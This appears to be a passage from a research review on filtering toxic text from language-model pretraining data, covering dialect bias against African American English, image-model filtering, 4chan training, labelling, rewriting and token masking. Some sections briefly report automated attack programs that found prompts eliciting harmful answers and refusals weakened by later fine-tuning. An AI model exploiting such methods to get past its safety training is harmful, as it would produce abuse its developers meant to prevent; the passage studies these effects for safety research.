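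As toxicity fell, false alarms would have made up a larger share of Perspective's flags even if its accuracy had stayed the same. Suppose a classifier flags 60% of toxic passages and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's output is toxic, the classifier flags 6.9% of the output, and about one flag in eight is wrong. If only 1% is toxic, it flags 1.6%, and more than three in five flags are wrong. The measured rate has fallen by 77%, although true toxicity has fallen by 90%. False alarms can therefore make a filter look less effective than it is, while politely worded hatred that the classifier misses makes the filter look more effective.

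### Continuations of AAE tweets

Welbl and colleagues also prompted the original model and the most strictly filtered one with the openings of tweets in AAE and White-aligned English. The Perspective figures are the same kind as before. The human figures are average ratings from 0 (everyone called a continuation harmless) to 1 (everyone called it toxic).

| Model | Perspective, AAE | Perspective, White-aligned | People, AAE | People, White-aligned |
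|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on C4 | 72% | 59% | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Above 0.05 removed | 22% | 14% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Perspective still scored the filtered model's text as toxic more often after openings in African American English (AAE), but human raters found similar levels of toxicity after openings in both dialects. The ratings may differ because the continuations of AAE tweets contained more AAE, which Perspective tends to score as toxic.

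However, the human result is too imprecise to show that the dialects were equal. It comes from 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect, and the standard errors for the filtered model are 0.03 and 0.04. The true average for AAE could plausibly be 0.08 higher than for White-aligned English, or 0.12 lower. The tweets also weren't matched for meaning, so some of Perspective's gap could come from what people were tweeting about.

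The drop in toxicity after AAE openings is better supported, since it appears in both Perspective's scores and the human ratings. Any harm this filter does to AAE speakers would have to be weighed against that benefit.

### Loss on text by and about different groups

Strict filtering made the models worse at predicting text in general. With the lowest threshold, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did about as well on C4 as a model less than a third of its size trained on unfiltered data. Its accuracy on LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. As in the 2023 experiment, much of this could come from training on less text. The human raters still found 97% of the filtered model's continuations comprehensible, compared with 98% of the original model's.

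Filtering raised the loss more for some groups than for others. In Wikipedia sentences about actors, the original model's loss was almost identical for women (3.414) and men (3.412), but filtering raised it more for women. Among four American ethnic groups, the loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best. A shortage of text can't easily explain these differences, because it would affect all the groups. But because the loss for sentences about Hispanic Americans started lower, the filtered model may still have predicted them as well as those about some other groups.

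For tweets, the original model's loss was 5.53 in AAE and 4.77 in White-aligned English. The gap of 0.76 means the model gave the correct next token less than half as much probability in AAE as in White-aligned English, on average. Filtering with Perspective widened this gap.

Welbl and colleagues warn that a small rise in loss doesn't prove that a filter is fair. They show this with a filter on a model's output. Suppose the filter accepts a document it dislikes with probability ε, and otherwise makes the model try again. The chance of producing any particular document then can't fall below ε times its original value, so for a document of *n* tokens,

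increase in loss per token ≤ −ln(ε)/*n*

Suppose the filter accepts only one in 100 million documents about women actors. The model will then almost never write about women actors. But −ln(10⁻⁸) is 18.4, so for a 500-token document the loss per token rises by at most 0.04, which a researcher could easily dismiss. The formula applies to output filters, but a model trained to imitate the filtered output perfectly would have the same bias and the same small rise in loss. Tests of pretraining filters therefore also need to examine what the models write.

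### Detoxifying a model after pretraining

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found larger gaps, but none of their methods filtered pretraining data. They started with a finished GPT-2 model and tried four ways of making it less toxic:

- **DAPT** trains the model further, on comments that people had rated as non-toxic.
- **PPLM** uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal activity as it writes.
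- **GeDi** combines the model's predictions with those of a second, smaller model.
- **Output filtering** generates ten continuations and returns the one a classifier rates least toxic.

The researchers measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so multiplying perplexity by a number above 1 adds to the loss. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, which added 0.74 to the loss, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets with identity mentions such as "gay" or "Muslim", which added 1.46.

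For AAE, the researchers compared tweets with White-aligned versions that had the same meaning, which is fairer than comparing unrelated tweets. Before detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on the AAE versions. As the researchers increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to almost 400, a gap in loss of about 6. This is an extreme case. A method that gives a few words almost no probability can raise perplexity enormously, and at GeDi's usual strength perplexity was almost infinite.

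Crowdworkers also compared continuations from the original and detoxified models, using 50 openings in each dialect. Detoxification reduced quality in both dialects but more in AAE, and the detoxified models were especially likely to change the subject after AAE openings. For instance, when judging which continuation stayed on topic, crowdworkers chose GeDi's half as often for AAE openings as for White-aligned ones.

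Xu and colleagues argue that speakers of AAE would have to switch to White-aligned English to get good results, but they didn't test this with users. Hartmann and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that filtering pretraining data with Perspective disproportionately removes minority text, but it can't support that directly because none of the four methods is a pretraining filter. DAPT is the closest, because it trains the model on selected text, but it also replaces varied web pages with online comments. Welbl and colleagues' experiment is better evidence on pretraining.

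### Filtered images and missing women

The clearest demonstration that a filter can change how a model portrays a group comes from image generation. OpenAI removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data for DALL·E 2, its 2022 image generator. To test the filter, the company trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, according to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*.

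The filtered model produced less explicit material, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more images of men than of women, and the filtered model produced images almost only of men. The filter reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests that the original data showed women in sexualised settings more often, and that the classifiers may also have been biased.

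These percentages seem too small to explain the change in the pictures. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up about 48% of their combined uses afterward. The filter may have removed pictures of women much more often in some categories than in others, or the model may have amplified a modest imbalance. OpenAI gives no counts for the "a ceo" pictures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

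OpenAI corrected the imbalance without restoring the deleted images. It trained a simple classifier to estimate whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, then gave each remaining image the weight

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% chance of being from the unfiltered data gets a weight of 0.8/0.2, so it counts four times as much in training. After reweighting, "man" and "woman" were both within 1% of their original frequencies. A model trained with the weights also behaved much more like the unfiltered model on the biased examples OpenAI had found.

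Reweighting can restore a group's share of the data but not the variety that the filter removed. If a filter deletes nine out of ten pictures of women at the beach, counting the remaining one ten times still leaves the model only one picture to learn from. Similarly, giving extra weight to the AAE that survives in C4 would also give extra weight to the song lyrics and imitation dialect in it.

OpenAI had set its thresholds to catch nearly all the unwanted images. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images didn't break any rules. For the next version, the company relaxed its broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for the worst material, partly to reduce the bias against generating women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

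### Dialect gaps in newer models

Newer language models still handle AAE less well than standard American English. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) traced this difference through each stage of building and using a model, using pairs of texts with the same meaning, one in each variety.

| Stage | What Yang compared | Result for AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | Tokens per word in paired tweets | 0.07 more |
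| Pretraining | Loss of nine base models on paired reasoning problems | 0.56 higher on average |
| Post-training | Scores from ten reward models, which rate answers during training | Higher or lower, depending on the task |
| Use | Accuracy of eight models on the same kind of problem | 1.5–5.7 percentage points lower |

With step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the problems in standard English and 88.0% in AAE. This is evidence that the model serves AAE users worse, since they are less likely to get the right answer to the same question. Adding misspellings and other random noise to the standard version lowered accuracy less than rewriting it in AAE.

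Tokenisation doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap in accuracy. When Yang split the problems into single characters for nine models, the gap widened for five and narrowed for four.

For pretraining, Yang also compared gradients, the adjustments that training on a text would make to a model's internal numbers. The gradients for two versions of the same problem in different dialects were less alike (average similarity 0.35) than those for two unrelated problems in standard English (0.57). Yang concludes that a change of dialect disrupts learning more than a change of subject. But unrelated problems from the same benchmarks share a format and a formal style, which probably makes their gradients more alike.

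The loss and accuracy gaps may also be partly artificial. The standard versions come from public benchmarks, some published in 2021, so the models were probably trained on some of them. That would improve their results on the standard wording more than on the AAE wording.

### How much could filtering explain?

Yang didn't train any models or test any filters, so we can't tell from the study how much of the 0.56 gap in loss comes from filtering. That depends on how quickly a model improves at AAE as the amount in its training data grows, which nobody seems to have measured. If each doubling of that amount lowered the loss on AAE by 0.05, each halving would raise it by 0.05. C4's word list removed 37% of documents labelled AAE, according to Deas and colleagues. That is about two-thirds of a halving, so it would account for 0.03 of the gap, or 6%. FineWeb-Edu's classifier cut the share of AAE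 about thirtyfold, or almost five halvings, which would account for 0.25, or 44%.

The 0.05 is an assumption, and a different figure would change both results in proportion. But the comparison suggests that a strict quality filter could matter several times more than a banned-word list. Developers also mix collections, so AAE that one filter removes may come in through another source.

Some of the gap would remain without any filter. AAE is rare even in lightly filtered web text, and its spelling varies more, so its next word may be harder to predict however much AAE a model has read. Yang's figures for other dialects also suggest that a large gap can arise without toxicity filtering. In texts that a program had rewritten using dialect rules, perplexity was 3.1 times as high for AAE as for standard English, 4.0 times for Indian English and 4.9 times for Singaporean English, yet the Dolma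 developers found little bias by country in their toxicity classifier. Rule-based rewriting may exaggerate some dialects more than others, though, so the order of these figures is less informative than their large size.

### Matched models and affected speakers

No published study of popularity or toxicity filters seems to have done everything needed to show that a filter makes a model serve a group worse. Researchers would need to train models with and without the filter, give both the same post-training, and have members of the group use them. Welbl and colleagues compared matched models, but on existing tweets and with general raters. OpenAI compared matched image models and reported its own observations.

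For *SLAyiNG*, Veloso, Hirlimann and colleagues (2025) collected 3,405 examples of more than 500 queer slang terms from subtitles, Reddit and podcasts. Thirty-three volunteers with a range of gender identities and sexualities checked part of the collection. The researchers then tested models from DataDecide, a set of billion-parameter models trained on different mixtures of data. Models trained on mixtures that included Common Crawl generally predicted the slang better than those trained on mixtures that included FineWeb. The mixtures differ in several ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one filter.

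Among the same models, those with less bias against queer people, as measured by a separate test of stereotypes, tended to be worse at predicting queer slang. All the models did worse on slang from African American and Latine communities than on slang not tied to an ethnic group. But reducing bias and learning slang don't have to conflict. When Veloso and colleagues trained one model further on their harmless examples of slang, its bias against queer people fell.

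Other recent studies did involve affected speakers, but they tested how chatbots should talk, not what filters do. In *Finding A Voice* (2025), AAE speakers who judged chatbot conversations rated chatbots writing in AAE no better than those writing in standard English. In *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), some participants thought an AAE-writing assistant sounded forced or like a prank. A model that produces less AAE isn't necessarily worse for AAE speakers, who may care more about whether it understands them.

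Post-training can also reduce the effects of filtering. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models trained with and without web text about AI, and the differences in their behaviour largely disappeared after post-training. The same may not happen with toxic text or dialect, since the study only filtered text about AI.

A convincing test would also have to be large. If one model answered 91% of questions correctly and another 88%, a three-point difference equal to GPT-5.5's dialect gap, researchers would need about 1,600 independent answers from each model for an 80% chance of detecting it. If a filter caused only a tenth of that gap, they would need well over 100,000 from each.

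## Can toxic text be kept and handled another way?

A toxicity filter makes a model write less abuse, but it also removes harmless text and can leave the model slightly worse at recognising abuse. Some researchers have therefore kept toxic text in the training data and tried to control what the model does with it. They have relied on post-training, labelled the toxic passages, rewritten them, or stopped the model from learning particular words.

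### The reasons for keeping it

Meta did no toxicity filtering for Llama 2, its 2023 model family. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) give three reasons in *Llama 2*. Training on toxic text makes a model useful for more tasks, such as classifying hate speech. Heavy filtering can accidentally erase some demographic groups from the data. Meta also expected the chat version to need fewer examples to learn safe behaviour. Soldaini and colleagues reviewed other developers' disclosures and concluded that Meta had apparently left the handling of toxicity to a later stage of training. Meta later changed its approach and used a blocklist for Llama 3.

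The claim about classification fits the later experiments with inverse filters, which slightly improved toxicity identification. For the claim about post-training, Li and colleagues offer an explanation in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, and shifting the activity along that direction strengthens or weakens the concept. Models have more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. The paper defines the entanglement of concept *i* as

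*Eᵢ* = max |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*|

where *vᵢ* is the concept's direction, with length 1, and the maximum runs over the directions *vⱼ* of all other concepts. If the entanglement is 0, a developer can turn the concept down without affecting any other. If it is close to 1, turning the concept down also changes something else.

The researchers first trained a tiny model with four dimensions on 12 artificial patterns, four of which they made rare. The rare patterns were more entangled than the rest, but the difference shrank as the rare patterns became more common. C4 contains little abuse, so a model trained on it may represent toxicity in a way that overlaps with ordinary subjects. Training on more abuse might separate toxicity from those subjects.

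### Adding 4chan to the training data

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues tried several ways of making their billion-parameter models less toxic. As described earlier, they had trained these models on C4, with posts from 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board making up as much as 25% of the data. The methods included a prompt asking for respectful output and activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxicity direction as it generates text.

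Of 384 attention heads (small components that combine information from different words), steering used only the 30 in which a probe could best tell toxic from harmless text. Adding 4chan text raised the probes' average accuracy only slightly, but it produced more heads with unusually high accuracy, and those heads matter most for steering.

The table compares the model trained without 4chan with the one trained on 10% 4chan. The two middle columns give Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' continuations of 3,000 openings from each test set. The last column gives the loss on ordinary web text.

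| Model and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No 4chan, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| No 4chan, prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| No 4chan, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| No 4chan, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| No 4chan, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan, prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
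| 10% 4chan, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Untreated, the 4chan model was more toxic than the other model on both tests. When both models were given the same prompt or the same strength of steering, the 4chan model was less toxic on both. But steering also raised its loss more, so it is fairer to compare the models at similar losses. The 4chan model with medium steering had about the same loss as the other model with strong steering (2.85 and 2.88). At those settings, its toxicity score was less than half the other model's on ToxiGen but slightly higher on RealToxicityPrompts. The 4chan model's lowest toxicity scores came at a loss of 3.23, where it gave the correct next token only a little over half the probability it had given before steering.

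After steering, toxicity was lowest in the model trained on 10% 4chan data. It rose again at higher percentages but stayed below that of the model trained without 4chan. For two standard kinds of post-training, 4chan data helped most at 10–15%. It made little difference when the model was then trained on example answers, lowering the ToxiGen score from 39.3 to 37.5 at best. It helped much more with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. There, the ToxiGen score fell from 38.9 to 26.9 and the RealToxicityPrompts score from 29.7 to 13.0.

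A developer who skipped the toxicity filter would probably end up with less than 10% toxic text in the training data. Mendu and colleagues classed 3.9% of FineWeb pages as toxic, which is closer to the 5% mixture that gave about half of the best improvement from direct preference optimisation. Reaching 10% of Beam's 23.8 trillion tokens would take about 2.4 trillion tokens of abusive text.

Li and colleagues also tested whether an attack program could find prompts that made the models produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests for the model trained without 4chan and 38.5% for the one trained with it. That difference could easily be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models.

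The 4chan models also trained on more text, which might explain their gain in accuracy. An appendix partly addresses this by comparing checkpoints with equal numbers of training tokens. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 31.2% with no 4chan data to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. The extra text therefore doesn't seem to be the reason, but the gain is small.

The results may not carry over to current models, which are far larger. For *N* concepts in *M* dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least

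√[(*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)]

With very many concepts, the minimum overlap is close to 1/√*M*, or about 0.03 for the 1,024 dimensions in these models and 0.01 for 8,192. Real overlaps can be much greater, but a larger model has more room to keep toxicity separate even if it has seen little abuse. The choice of source also matters, because posts from one notorious board are unlike much of what toxicity filters remove, such as erotic fiction, health pages and news reports.

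### Labelling toxic text

A developer can also label toxic passages during pretraining, so that the model learns from both toxic and harmless text and learns to tell them apart. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues scored every sentence with Detoxify, the open alternative to Perspective, and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. A four-sentence forum post with an insult in its third sentence might be marked good, good, bad, good. To get harmless text from the finished model, the user starts the prompt with the "good" marker.

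Without markers, a model learns to imitate the whole mixture:

P(text) = P(good) × P(text | good) + P(bad) × P(text | bad)

When the training text is labelled with markers, the model learns the two conditional probabilities separately, and starting with the "good" marker makes it write from P(text | good). The model still learns vocabulary, grammar and facts from the abusive sentences.

Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. Markers reduced the average toxicity score of the models' output by 92%, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering came second among the five methods they compared. The marked model was also slightly better than an ordinary one at LAMBADA, the test of predicting a passage's last word, while the filtered model was worse. Adding markers only during the last half or the last tenth of training worked less well.

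When another model searched for prompts that would provoke offensive replies, the marked model remained much less toxic than the ordinary one, but the marked model's toxicity rose through all ten rounds of the search. Detoxify both determined the markers and scored the output, so some of the 92% may come from the model learning what Detoxify rates as non-toxic.

Google used markers, called control tokens, in PaLM 2, a much larger model from 2023. Korbak and colleagues report that Google got good results for toxicity by adding them to only a fraction of the pretraining data.

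*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) used labels in ordinary language, either a toxicity score or a sentence stating whether the text was toxic. When Li and colleagues tried both kinds of label on their own models, toxicity on ToxiGen fell from 41.4 to 22.0 with score labels and 19.0 with sentence labels. But on RealToxicityPrompts it fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 with score labels and 30.1 with sentence labels. Labels may work well for some kinds of toxic prompt and hardly at all for others.

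Unlike filtering, labeling has the further drawback that anyone who can choose the label can ask for toxic text, as *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* acknowledges.

### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, combined filtering, rewriting and labelling in a series of 1.7-billion-parameter models. They scored pages for safety from 0 (safe) to 5, using the higher of two classifiers' scores. Llama 3.1 then rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 so that they explained the harm and gave context. In one example, the page for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), says rewritten passages also cover when people may discuss a subject in general terms.

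The researchers turned pages scoring 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned those dialogues into moral lessons. They also inserted a warning marker at 5% of the positions in unsafe text. When the finished model writes, a search program compares several continuations at each step and discards the half most likely to lead to the marker.

To test the models, the researchers gave them post-training that included refusals, then trained them further on school mathematics problems. Such training can weaken refusals even though it is unrelated to safety. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded afterwards, along with average accuracy on nine standard tests.

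| Training data | Harmful requests that succeed | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | – |
| Plus moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus warning markers and the search program | 8.4% | – |

Filtering alone made the models less safe on this measure, raising the success rate by 5 percentage points. Rewriting lowered the rate by 10.2 points compared with the filtered model, but by only 5.2 points compared with the unfiltered one. Refusals and moral lessons together lowered it by another 13.6 points, and markers with the search program by another 11.6. The researchers added each step on top of the previous ones, so a different order could have changed how much each contributed. The figures also appear to come from one model per row, so the increase from filtering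 could partly be chance.

The paper concludes that a model needs to see unsafe text to learn how to respond to it. That is plausible for refusals, but the test only measured how often models help with harmful requests, such as those for hacking or fraud. In earlier experiments, filtering substantially reduced how often models write insults, which this test didn't measure. A developer could reasonably conclude that filtering helps reduce abusive language even if it doesn't help teach refusals.

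### Rewriting sentence by sentence

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, tried to remove toxicity from a sentence while keeping its meaning. Their program instructs a language model to rewrite the sentence and compares its predictions at each step with those of a small model trained on hate speech. It then lowers the scores of tokens that the hate-speech model particularly favours. The strength of this penalty is

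α = ln(1 + δ) / [1 + ln(1 + δ)]

where δ measures how much the two models' predictions differ. If they agree, δ and the penalty are both 0. If δ is 1, α is about 0.41. The program writes 18 versions of each sentence and keeps the one with the best combination of low toxicity, according to Detoxify, and similarity to the original.

Shao and colleagues report in their abstract that the method cut GPT-2 XL's toxicity probability, the share of openings that led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries, from 0.42 to 0.18. But 0.42 is the best score that rival methods achieved. Untreated GPT-2 XL scored 0.54, so the reduction was larger than the abstract suggests.

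However, GPT-2 XL had already been pretrained on millions of ordinary web pages when the researchers trained it further on 640 rewritten texts of up to 256 tokens each. The result shows that a small amount of rewritten text can change what a finished model writes, but not what would happen if a developer rewrote the toxic parts of a whole pretraining collection.

An instruction to rewrite, used alone, lowered the toxicity probability only to 0.48. Adding the penalty lowered it to 0.26, still with one version of each sentence. The full method made the model's output much less varied, roughly halving the number of distinct three-word sequences relative to length. Accuracy on MMLU fell only from 31.8% to 30.8%.

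Detoxify both selected the rewrites and scored the final model, so a model can score well by expressing hatred politely. In one of the paper's examples, a sentence that used a slur to say Jewish people were in charge became "the Jews have taken control", which removed the slur but kept the conspiracy theory. In another, an insult about "noisy black chicks" became one about "noisy chicks", so it was still an insult but no longer mentioned race.

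Rewriting makes most sense when text is scarce. Arnett and colleagues rewrote the worst passages in old books and newspapers. They argue that developers working with web pages can delete everything toxic and still have enough to train on. Collections of public-domain text are too small for that.

### Hiding single tokens

Most filters delete whole pages, and Dolma's deletes sentences. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens to keep a model from learning a subject. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and didn't test toxicity.

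They trained a classifier to decide whether each token was medical, taking into account the words on both sides. In one version, called loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. A stricter version also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. If a 1,000-token article about farming contains 20 medical tokens, a page filter has to keep or delete all 1,000, while a token filter can filter just the 20.

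In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced medical knowledge as much as page filtering did, but reduced knowledge of biology less. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size trained, the model trained with placeholders was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With page filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The model trained with placeholders scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and about as well as an unfiltered model on subjects unrelated to medicine.

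The researchers then trained the models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered pages refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The placeholder result seems to conflict with the finding that removing toxic text makes toxicity harder to recognise, but Rathi and Radford give a plausible reason why toxicity may differ. A model can learn to refuse when it meets medical words it was never trained on. Abusive text is made largely of words the model has also seen in harmless text, so looking for unfamiliar words doesn't help much in recognising it.

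For the same reason, hiding tokens would probably work better on slurs than on hostile arguments. With loss masking, a model could read a slur quoted in a news report and learn from the rest of the report, without learning to write the slur. But a politely worded claim that a minority controls the banks has no single offensive token to hide.

When Rathi and Radford randomly changed some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Hiding more tokens compensated for poor labels when the model was large enough, but it also worsened predictions on other subjects. A toxicity filter might likewise have to hide many harmless words to catch most of the abusive ones.

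### What happens to a harmless post

Labelling, rewriting and masking all rely on a classifier or language model to find toxic text, so none of them avoids its biases. They differ in how a mistake affects the model being trained. The table shows what that model would learn under each method if a classifier flagged "I saw his ass yesterday", the harmless sentence in African American English (AAE) that Perspective rated as highly toxic.

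| Method | What the model would learn |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Nothing |
| No filtering | The whole sentence |
| Labelling | The whole sentence, marked as bad |
| Rewriting | Probably "I saw him yesterday" |
| Masking | Every word except "ass" |

Labelling should do the least damage to a model's understanding of AAE, because the model still trains on the original text, but it doesn't protect AAE in what the model writes. In Sap and colleagues' tests, one classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of AAE tweets and 9.0% of White-aligned ones. If AAE made up 1,000 of 100,000 harmless posts, a classifier with those error rates would label 537 AAE posts and 90,090 others as good, so AAE's share of the good text would be about 0.6% instead of 1%. A model prompted with the "good" marker would imitate roughly that mixture, as if a filter had removed the other posts.

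*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* labels text with Perspective and lists that classifier's bias against marginalised communities as a limitation. A model trained with a classifier's scores can also inherit its tendency to miss abuse. *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole* (2023) states that PaLM 2's developers used Perspective scores in training. On a sample of 12,700 texts, it found that PaLM 2's safety ratings correlated with Perspective's scores. PaLM 2 did not rate some horrific passages as highly unsafe, and the paper conjectures that Perspective's faults were the cause.

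Rewriting could be worse for dialect than deletion in one respect, because it replaces AAE with standard English on the same subject and may add a warning. Shao and colleagues count the loss of non-standard spellings as an expected effect of their method, but many of those spellings could be dialect. Maini and colleagues' classifiers were deliberately strict, and the combined scores flagged many safe pages. One language model they tested gave a page about robotic sunglasses a score of 4, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. Rewriting such a page would preserve more information than deleting it, but might add a warning about a danger that doesn't exist.

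Masking removes only the flagged words, but it would tend to remove the same words each time. A model might learn AAE's grammar from the rest of each sentence and never learn to use some of the dialect's most common expressions.

Li and colleagues avoided using a classifier on the training data by choosing one source that was almost entirely toxic, but bias can still enter when a developer steers the model afterwards. They used probes trained on Jigsaw's rated comments to list the 50 tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each of two models. The list included "Gay" and "rapper" for the model trained only on C4, and "Jew" and "Jews" for the model trained on 25% 4chan data. Steering away from toxicity might therefore also steer a model away from mentioning these groups. None of these experiments seems to have measured the effect on AAE, though Xu and colleagues had found that other ways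 of detoxifying a finished model harmed its handling of AAE more than its handling of White-aligned English.

### The case for removing it

Keeping toxic text is riskier when a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Meta released Llama 2's base models as well as its chat models. Touvron and colleagues warn developers to use the models only after substantial safety training, but someone who downloads a base model can skip that training. If Li and colleagues' 4chan model were released this way, people could use the untreated version, which scored 46.1 for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 31.2 for the model trained without 4chan.

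The effects of post-training can also weaken with further training. Maini and colleagues' models refused nearly all harmful requests immediately after safety training, but after later training on mathematics, the model pretrained on unfiltered data complied with 38.8% of them. Even before any post-training, their full set of pretraining measures cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 44% to 11%. Those measures kept much of the harmful material in rewritten form, so the results support changing the pretraining data but not necessarily deleting the harmful parts.

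The evidence for deletion is stronger when the aim is to keep knowledge out of a model. Rathi and Radford compared filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. In their largest models, restoring medical ability took 13 times as much training text after filtering that replaced tokens with placeholders as it did after unlearning. But writing an insult takes no rare knowledge, and abusive text for retraining is easy to find. Filtering abuse out of an open-weight model's training data probably protects people who use the model carelessly more than it stops someone who wants abuse.

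Rathi and Radford suggest that developers of closed models could offer the public a filtered version and give trusted users one with the full range of abilities. For toxicity, the trusted users might be companies that moderate comments. Developers wouldn't have to train both versions from scratch, because most of the effect of filtering medical text came early in training. They could train one filtered model, keep a copy for the public, and train another copy further on the removed text.
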